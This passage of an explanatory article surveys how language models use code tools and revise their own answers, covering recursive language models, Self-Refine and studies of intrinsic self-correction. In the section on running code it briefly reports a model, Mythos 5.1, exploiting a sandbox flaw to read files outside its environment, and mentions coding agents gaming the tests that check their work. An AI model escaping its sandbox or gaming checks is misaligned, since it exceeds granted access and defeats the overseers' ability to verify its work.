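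The absolute scores are probably too high, because the test software checked each answer against the correct one and let the model continue if it was wrong. All three formats had this help, but a model that needs fewer turns to reach an answer has more turns left to guess again.

### Models that call themselves from code

A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once, and accuracy often falls well before the text reaches that limit. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) kept long text out of the window by storing it as a variable in Python. Their system gives the model only the text's length, its opening and instructions for accessing the rest. The model writes code to examine parts of the text, and that code can call a language model on any part, including inside a loop. After each step, the model receives only a short extract of what the code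 printed. The process ends when the code stores a final answer.

In the main experiment, GPT-5 wrote the code and the smaller GPT-5-mini handled the calls. The table shows scores out of 100.

| Test | Length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Code, no model calls | Code with model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions across 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| Questions about a code repository | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
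| Labelling and counting entries | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| Comparing pairs of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

GPT-5 could not answer the questions across 1,000 documents by itself because the text exceeded its 272,000-token context window. On that test and the repository test, most of the gain came from searching the text with code. OpenCode, a coding agent, did slightly better on both (94.0 and 64.0) when the text was in a file.

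The labelling test resembles the email example, because the model has to judge what each entry means before code can count them. Code without model calls did worse than GPT-5 alone, and adding the calls raised the score by 20 points. The average cost per question rose from $0.14 for GPT-5 alone to $0.43. Both tests on entries are small, with 50 questions on labelling and 20 on pairs.

### A recent model with and without Python

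Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises results for Mythos 5, a 2026 Anthropic model since followed by Mythos 5.1. On ChartMuseum, a test of reading charts, Mythos 5 scored 85.9% without Python and 93.2% with it. With Python, its score also rose from 88.9% to 90.7% on questions about scientific figures, and from 87.3% to 90.7% on finding items in screenshots. Mowshowitz labels one such pair of scores in the opposite order, but he also says Mythos 5 had improved mainly without tools, which makes sense only if the lower score is the one without them.

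Its weaker predecessor, Mythos Preview, gained more from Python, with increases of 11.5 points on the charts, 6.9 on the figures and 13.7 on the screenshots. These tests measure image reading, so they give little evidence of how much Python would help Mythos 5 with long calculations.

### What running code costs

Generated code can do damage or run forever, so developers run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the computer, and often set a time limit. Sandboxes can have vulnerabilities, and Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit one to read files outside its environment. The company rated the incident as low severity.

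A sandbox does not protect against programs that run but answer the wrong question, which are common. When Tong and colleagues looked at programs that failed, 70% had run normally and returned a wrong answer. The rest had syntax errors (9%), crashed (12%) or ran out of time (9%). Programs that run but return wrong answers are a separate problem from coding agents gaming the tests meant to check their work.

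Code can also weaken the reasoning behind a correct answer. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) gave seven models 1,000 competition maths problems for which code is useful but not enough. Access to Python raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%. On the problems with correct answers, however, GPT-5 judged the solution written without Python to be better reasoned than the one written with it 52.4% of the time. In one example, a model could have derived a minimum but instead tried many values and reported the smallest result.

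That preference is slight, and it was reversed for two of the seven models, Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini. It grew with the number of times a model ran code. Telling GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as hints improved its reasoning, according to the same judge, but cut its accuracy from 27.0% to 25.1%. A numerical search may be enough for someone who needs only the number, but not for someone who needs a proof.

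Models also use tools when they don't need them. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) sorted GSM8K questions into easy and hard by whether a model could usually solve them without tools. Six leading models averaged 0.53 tool calls per easy question and 0.58 per hard one. With tools available, accuracy rose from 16.4% to 46.0% on the hard questions but fell from 93.2% to 86.4% on the easy ones. The sorting itself may explain part of both changes, since a question that a model solved by luck counts as easy and is likely to go worse on the next attempt. The nearly equal number of calls is stronger evidence that the models were poor at identifying which questions needed tools.

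Zeng and colleagues trace some needless tool calls to training that rewards only correct final answers and so doesn't penalize extra calls. When they also rewarded efficiency, tool calls fell by more than 60% with no loss of accuracy. Prompting is less selective. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), instructions that discouraged tool use also reduced calls on hard tasks, where the models needed them.

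## How does Self-Refine work?

Basic Self-Refine gets no external feedback, such as the output of running code, so any improvement has to come from abilities the model already had but did not fully use in its first answer.

### The loop

Madaan and colleagues wrote Self-Refine's three prompts separately for each task. Call the prompts for drafting, criticising and rewriting $p_{\text{gen}}$, $p_{\text{fb}}$ and $p_{\text{refine}}$. If *M* is the model, *x* is the input and the bars join pieces of text, the procedure is:

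1. The model writes a first answer, $y_0 = M(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, x)$.
2. The model criticises the current answer, $fb_t = M(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$, where *t* starts at 0.
3. A stop rule checks the feedback and the number of rounds so far. If the rule says to stop, $y_t$ is the final answer.
4. Otherwise the model rewrites the answer, $y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$, and the process returns to step 2.

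The prompt for criticism contains only the latest draft, while the prompt for rewriting also includes earlier drafts. Madaan and colleagues suggest that the earlier drafts help by showing the model what not to write again.

Depending on the task, Self-Refine stops after a fixed number of rounds or on a signal in the feedback, such as a score or a remark that nothing needs fixing. With the usual limit of four rounds, one input can take nine model calls: the first answer, four critiques and four rewrites. The rewriting prompts grow each round because they include all the earlier drafts and critiques. Over four rounds they contain ten drafts and ten critiques in total (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 of each). If each draft is 300 tokens and each critique is 200, the model reads 5,000 tokens of history, on top of the instructions and examples.

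When the model writes acronyms or dialogue, its feedback includes scores, and Self-Refine returns the draft with the highest total, which may not be the last one. For dialogue, it excludes the first reply, so it always returns a revision, even if the original was better.

### Specific and actionable feedback

Suppose the task is to speed up a Python function that adds the whole numbers from 1 to *n*:

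```python
def total(n):
    result = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        result += i
    return result
```

For *n* = 1,000,000, this loop performs a million additions. Useful feedback would be that the loop is slow because it adds every number in turn, and that the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the same sum directly. The model can then write:

```python
def total(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
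```

Madaan and colleagues want feedback to be specific and actionable. Specific feedback identifies the part of the output to change, such as a loop, and actionable feedback proposes a change likely to help, such as replacing the loop with a formula. Feedback like "Make this code more efficient" does neither.

The model learns to write such feedback from examples in the prompts. Each example in the feedback prompt has an input, a draft and a critique, and those in the rewriting prompt also have an improved draft. The dialogue prompt also has a scoring guide with ten qualities, such as relevance, engagement and safety, each worth up to three points. Self-Refine therefore needs no training data, but someone must decide what a good answer looks like and write that into the prompts.

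One set of examples shows how a critique can miss something simple. The model has to write a sentence using the concepts "animal", "catch", "horse", "lasso" and "ride". In the first draft, a horse catches a lasso and rides on it. The critique points out that this makes no sense and that "animal" is missing. After two rewrites, a cowboy catches the horse with a lasso and rides it, and the critique lists no missing concepts even though the word "animal" is still absent. Whoever wrote the example may have counted the horse.

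### Seven tasks, two kinds of score

Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine on seven tasks with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. In the table, an arrow separates scores before and after refinement, and a "v" separates the shares of comparisons won by the first answer and by the refined one.

| Task | What the numbers measure | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code optimisation | Programs made faster | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
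| Code readability | Variables with suitable names | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Maths (GSM8K) | Correct answers | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |
| Dialogue replies | Comparisons won | 36.4 v 63.6 | 40.1 v 59.9 | 25.4 v 74.6 |
| Reversing a review's sentiment | Comparisons won | 8.8 v 30.4 | 11.4 v 43.2 | 3.8 v 36.2 |
| Acronyms for titles | Comparisons won | 41.6 v 56.4 | 27.2 v 37.2 | 30.4 v 56.0 |
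| Constrained generation (a sentence using 20–30 concepts) | Comparisons won | 16.0 v 39.7 | 2.8 v 33.5 | 4.4 v 61.3 |

In the head-to-head tasks, a judge, usually GPT-4, sees the model's first and refined outputs and picks the better one. In the dialogue task, the judge preferred GPT-4's refined reply 74.6% of the time and its first reply 25.4% of the time. If refinement made no difference, each share would be around 50%. Madaan and colleagues list the result as a gain of 49.2 points, but that is the difference between the two shares and cannot be compared with a gain in accuracy. Their headline average improvement of 20 points combines both kinds of number.

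The head-to-head scores cannot rank the models' first drafts either. GPT-4's first replies have a lower share than ChatGPT's because GPT-4's own revisions beat them more often, and this does not show that GPT-4's first replies were worse than ChatGPT's. Madaan and colleagues overlook this when they use such scores to argue that Self-Refine brings out potential missing from a strong model's first answers. In sentiment reversal and acronym writing, the two shares add up to less than 100% because the judge could call a tie, as it did for 60% of GPT-4's sentiment reversals.

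In constrained generation, GPT-4's score for covering the required concepts rose from 15.0 to 45.0. The results in the table come from a stricter test, in which a sentence wins only if it makes sense and covers more of the concepts than its rival. Some of this gain may not come from revision. The feedback prompt asks which concepts are missing, while the first prompt only implies that all of them are required. When other researchers later stated this requirement in the first prompt, Self-Refine's advantage disappeared.

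GPT-4 is a risky judge of its own writing because models tend to overrate their own text, though here it wrote both candidates. Claude 2 also favoured GPT-4's refined outputs, by 64.7% to 30.6% in dialogue and 49.2% to 32.0% for acronyms. In 100 dialogues, people preferred GPT-4's refined reply in 54, the first reply in 16 and neither in 30. Excluding ties, the refined reply won 77% of the time, close to the automatic judge's figure.

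The gains on code are easier to interpret. With Self-Refine, GPT-4 sped up 36.0% of programs, compared with 38.2% for human-written solutions. GPT-4's 8.7-point gain is well outside the margins of error, which are under four points on each score, but ChatGPT's 3.6-point gain is not.

### What the feedback contributes

Asking a model to rewrite its answer might help even without a critique. To test this, Madaan and colleagues compared specific feedback with generic feedback and with no feedback. They used ChatGPT for two tasks and GPT-3.5 for a third, acronym generation.

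| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code optimisation | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Sentiment reversal | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Specific feedback did best on all three tasks, but it beat generic feedback by a large margin only on sentiment reversal. Without feedback on that task, ChatGPT either repeated its draft or made unrelated changes. The score of 0 means that the rewrites were no better than the first outputs, not that every review was wrong.

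The differences in code optimisation are small enough to be due to chance. A separate experiment with Codex gives stronger evidence for this task. Codex sped up 9.7% of programs on its first attempt. After two rounds, it sped up 15.6% with full feedback, but only 10.4% in a simplified version without it.

### More rounds or more first drafts

Averaged over the three models, quality rose with each round on the three tasks that Madaan and colleagues tracked:

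| Task | First draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code optimisation | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
| Sentiment reversal | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 |
| Constrained generation | 12.1 | 26.1 | 39.6 | 46.1 |

The gains from successive rounds of refinement shrink at different speeds across tasks. Code optimisation gained 5.0 points in the first round and 0.9 in each of the next two. Constrained generation gained about 14 points in each of the first two rounds and 6.5 in the third, probably because each critique could reveal more missing concepts. Sentiment reversal improved slowly, by 1.0, 1.2 and 0.7 points.

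Madaan and colleagues compare this pattern to gradient descent, a method that improves a solution through repeated small steps and usually slows down as it approaches the best one. The comparison is loose because a language model's revisions are not guaranteed to improve its answer. For example, the model's four successive acronyms for one long title scored 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. The second was easier to pronounce and spell than the first, but the third lost most of that improvement. The system therefore keeps the best-scoring acronym instead of the last.

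Self-Refine produces several answers, so it might do better simply because it has more chances to produce a good one. To test this, Madaan and colleagues had ChatGPT write four independent answers to each input and asked people to compare all four with the single refined answer. People still preferred the refined answer for both acronyms and sentiment reversal.

That comparison did not give both methods equal compute, since four rounds of Self-Refine can take nine model calls. It is also weak evidence about questions with one correct answer, where one of four fresh attempts might be right and a vote or a test could find it. For acronyms and reviews, the model revises using critiques that identify which qualities to improve, but it writes the fresh samples without that guidance.

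### Why maths did not improve

For maths, the model writes its solution as a Python program, and the feedback step looks for mistakes in it. One example in the prompts concerns 240 cups that together cost $1,200 less than six plates at $6,000 each. The faulty program gives each cup the price of a plate, $6,000. The critique explains that the price of the cups depends on the total for the plates, and the rewrite calculates

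$$\frac{6 \times 6000 - 1200}{240} = \frac{34800}{240} = 145,$$

so each cup costs $145.

In practice, ChatGPT rarely found such mistakes. In 94% of cases, its feedback was that everything looked good. Its first answers were wrong 25.2% of the time, so even if every objection it raised was justified, it missed at least three-quarters of its wrong answers. The wording of the examples may have contributed. They state that the program contains an error, but they also go through it step by step and mark the correct steps with "looks good", a phrase the model could easily copy.

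Madaan and colleagues say mathematical errors can be hard to spot because they may be limited to one line in a solution that otherwise reads well. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey of methods that use language as feedback, calls the general problem circularity, meaning that a critic with the same blind spots as the writer is unlikely to notice what the writer missed. If a mistake comes from a fact the model doesn't know, more self-criticism cannot supply that fact.

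To separate spotting an error from fixing it, Madaan and colleagues also tried oracle labels, so that the model rewrote only wrong answers. The detailed results fall short of the gains of 5% or more that they describe:

- GPT-3.5 rose from 64.1% to 68.9%.
- ChatGPT rose from 74.8% to 76.2%.
- GPT-4 rose from 92.9% to 93.8%.

ChatGPT thus fixed only about one in 18 of its wrong answers, even though the experiment had it revise only wrong ones. Detecting wrong answers was therefore only part of the difficulty. The answer key did not show where the mistake was, and the model still had to write the critique itself.

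An analysis of 35 successful and 35 failed attempts at maths and code optimisation also suggests that poor feedback causes most failures. In 33% of the failures the feedback put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it proposed the wrong fix. Only 6% of failures came from the model applying good feedback badly. In 33% of the successes, the model fixed the problem even though the feedback was partly wrong.

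The 6% figure probably does not hold for every kind of task. In a similar analysis of dialogue, Madaan and colleagues found that the model ignored feedback in 25% of cases and introduced a new problem in 20%. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment, *Feedback Friction*, in which models kept wrong answers even when a critic with access to the correct answers gave them targeted critiques.

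Self-Refine raised one maths accuracy score from 22.1% to 59.0% when ChatGPT worked from instructions without examples. Much of the gain came from fixing a formatting mistake, because 71% of the first programs lacked the line that returns the answer. A missing line is easy to see without solving the problem again. When the first program was valid, refinement did not improve accuracy.

### Weaker and newer models

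Self-Refine needs a model that can follow all three prompts. Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023, wrote reasonable first drafts but often failed to produce feedback in the required format. Even when researchers supplied the feedback, it frequently repeated its draft or invented a conversation. In one test, it was asked to rewrite a positive restaurant review as a negative one. It did so at first, but then produced an empty critique, switched to a Las Vegas hotel copied from the examples in its prompt, and praised the hotel in its final version.

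Madaan and colleagues then let Vicuna write the first maths solution and had ChatGPT criticise and rewrite it. Accuracy rose from 24.2% to 40.5%. Since ChatGPT solved 74.8% of the maths problems in the main experiments, it would probably have done better starting afresh than repairing Vicuna's drafts. The larger open model Llama-2-70B could run the whole loop. Its refined acronyms beat its first ones by 53.1 to 22.3, but its maths accuracy rose only from 37.6% to 37.8%.

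Models from 2025 still had trouble finding what to fix. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 difficult problems in 11 fields, including law, maths and the humanities. They marked each answer against a checklist averaging ten items. When models had up to five turns to improve their answers unaided, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose by 1.8 points to 31.3. Unlike in Self-Refine, the models received no separate critique before revising.

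When Lee and colleagues instead told the models which checklist items their answers had missed, most large models scored above 90 within five turns. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4. The feedback came from the same checklist that determined the score, so the models were given the exact criteria they had failed to meet. Still, like the earlier error analysis, the contrast suggests that these models could make the changes once they knew which ones to make.

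Rerunning Self-Refine on a newer model gave better results on some questions with checkable answers. In *ATLAS*, Qin, Cao and Xie (2026) ran the loop on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without early stopping, which lets it end before the last round.

| Test | First answer | Self-Refine | Self-Refine, no early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Verified (expert-level questions) | 48.0 | 53.0 | 58.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 77.1 | 80.6 | 82.3 |
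| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 83.3 | 82.8 | 85.4 |
| BabyVision (visual reasoning) | 19.6 | 21.4 | 21.1 |

Three of the four scores were higher without early stopping, which suggests that the model often approved a draft it could still have improved. The extra rounds also take more computation, and some differences are small. The GPQA scores, for example, are consistent with a test of 198 questions. On a test of that size, standard Self-Refine got one fewer question right than the first answers did, and the version without early stopping got four more.

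## Can a model correct its reasoning without outside feedback?

Self-Refine left maths scores almost unchanged, but other researchers in 2023 reported that models could correct their own reasoning, with gains of about 7% on GSM8K and 15% on common-sense questions. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that those gains depended on the answer key. Without it, the revised answers were no better than the first ones and sometimes much worse. They introduced the term intrinsic self-correction for revision without outside feedback.

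### With and without the answer key

Huang and colleagues followed the procedure behind the earlier gains:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A second prompt tells it to review its answer and find problems with it.
3. A third prompt tells it to improve the answer based on those problems.

Steps 2 and 3 make up one refinement round, and the model could go through up to two rounds. In the first version, the researchers compared each answer with the answer key and stopped as soon as it was right, so the key served as an oracle label. In the second version, they ran both rounds on every question without looking at the key. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

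| Model and test | First answer | Up to two rounds, with labels | Two rounds, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test with five options per question. On HotpotQA, the models answered from memory, without the Wikipedia articles.

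All six scores rose with labels and fell without them. Without labels, GPT-3.5 got 16 fewer answers right out of 1,319 on GSM8K and one fewer out of 100 on HotpotQA, which could be chance. GPT-4's drop on GSM8K is clearer, at 13 fewer out of 200. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-3.5 fell sharply to 38.1% after one round and recovered only slightly in the second.

The result also depends on the model. Huang and colleagues used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 because the March version almost always approved its first answer.

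### What an oracle label is worth

An oracle label protects every right answer from revision and gives every wrong answer another chance, which helps even if the model can't find its own mistakes. To measure this effect, Huang and colleagues replaced the model's revisions with random guesses among the options not yet tried.

GPT-3.5's first answers on CommonsenseQA were wrong 24.2% of the time. A wrong answer leaves four options, one of which is right, so the first guess fixes a quarter of the errors and adds 6.05 points, for a total of 81.85%. The remaining 18.15% of questions have three options left, so the second guess fixes a third of them and adds another 6.05 points. In general, if the first answers have accuracy $a_0$, accuracy after *k* guesses is

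$$a_k = a_0 + \frac{k}{4}(1 - a_0).$$

Two rounds of guessing reach 87.9% and four rounds reach 100%, without any reasoning. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% with labels, less than two points above guessing. GPT-4 reached 85.5%, below the 91.0% for guessing. A model can do worse than guessing because it may repeat a wrong answer, while a guesser never returns to an option that the label has ruled out.

GSM8K answers are numbers, so a model can't guess from a short list of options. But GPT-3.5's 8.4-point gain there was also measured with right answers protected from revision, and it disappeared without that protection.

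### A prompt that expects mistakes

Asking a model to find problems in its answer implies that there are some. In one GSM8K question, Terry eats two yogurts a day and four yogurts cost $5.00, so the 60 yogurts he eats in 30 days cost $75. GPT-3.5 got this right. When the next prompt told it to find problems, it marked its correct figure of $2.50 a day as an error and changed the answer to $37.50.

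The same instruction can also lead a model to correct its answer. In one problem, Christina invites 16 people to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags for each, because a quarter of them won't come. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the quarter twice and got nine bags, then corrected the error on review and got 12.

Asking a model to find problems with its answer works badly on CommonsenseQA because the wrong options are often loosely relevant to the question. *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question asking where to find a snake in tall grass. GPT-3.5 first chose "field", the correct answer. When told to find problems, it responded that snakes also live in forests and switched to "tropical forest". When a neutral prompt asked it to verify whether "field" was the most appropriate answer, it kept "field".

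Liu and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks at a temperature of zero. With the prompts from Huang and colleagues, GPT-4's average score fell from 89.1% to 80.5% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 73.8% to 62.1%. With neutral prompts, all four models improved, by 0.6 to 1.1 points. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 went from 77.6% to 77.9%. These results are good evidence that the prompts' wording caused much of the accuracy loss found in 2023, but a gain of about one point is small for three times as many model calls.

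Temperature matters more when a model's review gives the verdict before the reasons, as GPT-3.5's reviews tended to do. If the model assigns 80% probability to "correct" and 20% to "incorrect", sampling at a temperature of 1, the setting in the 2023 experiment, produces the less likely verdict one time in five, and the model then writes reasons to support it. At a temperature of 0, it always gives the more likely verdict. GPT-4 usually gave its reasons first, and its results barely changed with temperature.

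One of the smaller experiments by Liu and colleagues suggests that some reported gains from revision may come from getting the model to reason. GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% on CommonsenseQA when the first prompt did not ask for reasoning. Having the model review its answers, giving reasons before its verdict, raised this to 75.92%, exactly what it scored in a single pass with chain of thought. The gain is only about seven questions.

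Huang and colleagues had anticipated the objection about prompts. They accepted that some wording might improve results on a particular benchmark, but argued that searching for it brings in outside feedback, because the researcher needs labelled examples to know which wording works. Neutral wording can be justified without such a search, so this reply doesn't refute the argument by Liu and colleagues. A later test weakens their argument more. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested five revision prompts with 11 open-weight models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. All five prompts lowered average accuracy. The neutral one did the least harm, and the prompts that pushed hardest for a change turned the most correct answers into wrong ones.

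### Counting what revision fixes and what it spoils

Revision changes a score only when it turns a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. If all the terms are shares of the whole test, then

$$\text{new accuracy} = \text{old accuracy} + \text{wrong-to-right} - \text{right-to-wrong}.$$

In a June 2026 experiment by Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, answered 38.20% of a set of hard reasoning questions correctly at the first attempt. Revision fixed 14.80% of all its answers and spoiled 9.60%, so its new accuracy was

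$$38.20 + 14.80 - 9.60 = 43.40.$$

An oracle label sets the last term to zero, which is why a score can never fall when researchers use one.

The model corrected 24% of the answers it first got wrong (14.8 of 61.8 percentage points) and spoiled 25% of those it first got right (9.6 of 38.2 points). Its accuracy rose only because it started with more wrong answers than right ones.

Let *a* be the accuracy of the first answers, *R* the recovery rate and *H* the harm rate. The change in accuracy is

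$$(1-a)R - aH,$$

which is positive only when

$$\frac{R}{H} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

*Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, a 2026 study, proposes running another round only if the model is expected to fix more answers than it spoils. A model that is right half the time needs only to fix wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. If it is right 95% of the time, it must fix wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

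In Zhang's data, Llama 3.1 70B initially answered 89.3% of the BoolQ questions correctly. Revision fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones. At that initial accuracy, the recovery rate had to be 8.4 times the harm rate to break even, but it was about 6.4 times. Revision fixed 122 answers and spoiled 159, so accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

The same two rates set a limit on what repeated rounds can achieve. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the accuracy after *t* rounds as

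$$a_t = U - \alpha^t (U - a_0),$$

where *U* is the level that accuracy approaches and *α* determines how slowly it gets there. If *R* and *H* stay constant from round to round, the accounting rule gives the same formula, with $U = R/(R+H)$ and $\alpha = 1 - R - H$. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, *U* is about 48.8% and *α* about 0.51. A second round would take it to about 46%, and no number of rounds would take it past 48.8%. The true limit may well be lower, since the first round probably fixes the easiest errors.

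### Large gains on puzzles that are easy to check

Stav and colleagues tested five models, all newer than those in the 2023 experiment. They ran the models at a temperature of zero, with no answer key or tools during revision. The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after revision, separated by an arrow.

| Model | SAT puzzles | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
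|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

BBEH (BIG-Bench Extra Hard) is a harder successor to BIG-Bench Hard. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions, and the experiment used only the multiple-choice ones without images. The last row combines two models because Google withdrew a preview of Gemini 3 Pro partway through the experiment, so Stav and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for Humanity's Last Exam.

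By far the largest gains came on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) puzzles. A SAT puzzle has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one true term. Suppose the clauses are "*x* or not *y*", "*y* or *z*" and "not *x* or not *z*". Making *x* true, *y* false and *z* true breaks the third clause, but changing *y* to true and *z* to false satisfies all three. With many variables, finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one takes a single pass down the list. The revision prompt told the models to check their answers clause by clause, and none of them turned more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

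This is a success for intrinsic self-correction, but it has limited practical use because a few lines of code can make the same check without errors.

The gains on open-ended BBEH questions are harder to interpret. All five models improved, DeepSeek V3.1 by almost 12 points. However, the first prompt told the model to act as "a precise short-answer engine" and give the exact string or number requested, while the prompts for criticism and rewriting called for reasoning. Part of the gain may therefore simply come from chain of thought, as with GPT-3.5 on CommonsenseQA, although some models would have reasoned even under the first prompt.

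On multiple-choice questions, revision often introduced about as many errors as it fixed. On the multiple-choice half of BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers and spoiled 13.25%, a net loss of half a point. On Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek V3.1 first answered 13.5% of questions correctly, then spoiled 8.5 points of that, a harm rate of 63%. It still gained 6.5 points overall, because 86.5% of its first answers were wrong and it fixed about one in six of those. When accuracy is that low, almost any change of answer has a fair chance of helping.

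Gemini Pro, the strongest model, gained the least outside SAT. Stav and colleagues dropped questions that received no response, and Gemini Pro's percentages on Humanity's Last Exam match a remaining set of 161 questions. On that set, it corrected 17 wrong answers and changed 15 right answers to wrong ones. Its gain on multiple-choice BBEH was about four questions.

Stav and colleagues also tested models on three word games, where most of the changes in score could have been due to chance. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to some words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Gemini Pro kept its first clue in more than half of its turns, and its average score rose from 1.89 to 2.07.

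These results all compare revision only with a single first answer, although revision took two model calls on SAT and the games and three on the other tests. Stav and colleagues did not test self-consistency, so the study shows that extra calls can help on some tasks, but not that revision is the best use of them.

### Finding, locating and fixing

A model that fails to correct an error might not have noticed it, might not know where it is, or might be unable to fix it. Li tried to separate these possibilities in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (January 2026). Three models answered 500 of the more complex GSM8K questions, and Li then gave each model its own wrong solutions. One prompt asked whether the solution was correct, and another asked the model to verify it and correct any errors. A third condition added the model's own guess about which step had gone wrong.

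| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers right | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Wrong answers tested | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Judged to be wrong | 17 (57%) | 137 (82%) | 15 (10%) |
| Fixed without a hint | 5 (17%) | 45 (27%) | 43 (29%) |
| Fixed with its own hint | 8 (27%) | 26 (15%) | 19 (13%) |
| Fixed in up to three rounds | 6 (20%) | 114 (68%) | 90 (61%) |

DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate model, fixed the smallest share of its errors. Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox and suggests that strong models make fewer but deeper mistakes, such as misreading the question, while weak models make many arithmetic errors that they can catch when they recheck their work.

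The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. DeepSeek-Chat had only 30 errors, and the 95% confidence interval for its 17% repair rate, 6% to 35%, overlaps with the intervals for both other models. Three more repairs would have put it level with GPT-3.5. The breakdown of error types is even weaker evidence, partly because the models classified their own errors. Li reports that 44% of DeepSeek-Chat's errors came from setting up the problem wrongly, but no whole number out of 30 gives 44%, so the breakdown must cover only some of them.

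Li tested error detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. GPT-3.5's 82% may therefore reflect a tendency to call solutions wrong more than an ability to find errors. Claude 3 Haiku fixed 43 solutions but judged only 15 to be wrong, so it must have fixed at least 28 that it had judged correct when asked directly. It probably did this by solving the problem again and getting a different result.

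Li says that location hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat fixed eight errors with them and five without. The other two models did clearly worse with the hints. The models produced these hints themselves, so the hints may have pointed to the wrong step.

The high scores after three rounds are the least reliable numbers in the study. Li defines them as the best rate achieved across the rounds and doesn't state whether the answer key was used to stop revision once a model was right. If it was, these are oracle-label results, with the same flaw as those from 2023. Even if it wasn't, the key had already been used to choose which answers to revise.

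For the same reason, the study cannot show how many right answers revision would have spoiled. GPT-3.5's 45 repairs add nine percentage points to its score on the 500 questions, but spoiling 14% of its 332 right answers would have cancelled that gain. For DeepSeek-Chat, spoiling five of its 470 right answers would have erased its gain.

Knowing the right answer doesn't necessarily make a model good at explaining its mistake. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested eight small open-weight models on arithmetic and logic questions. For each wrong answer, they showed the model its reasoning and the correct answer and asked it to write a hint that would lead to the solution without giving it away. The model then retried the question with the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 points, even though it could not fall because only wrong answers were retried.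 Many of the hints were too general or made no sense, and longer hints were associated with smaller gains.

The experiment had no control group that tried again without a hint, so part of that small gain may come from the second attempt itself. The models had at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and larger ones would probably write better hints.

### When self-correction should work

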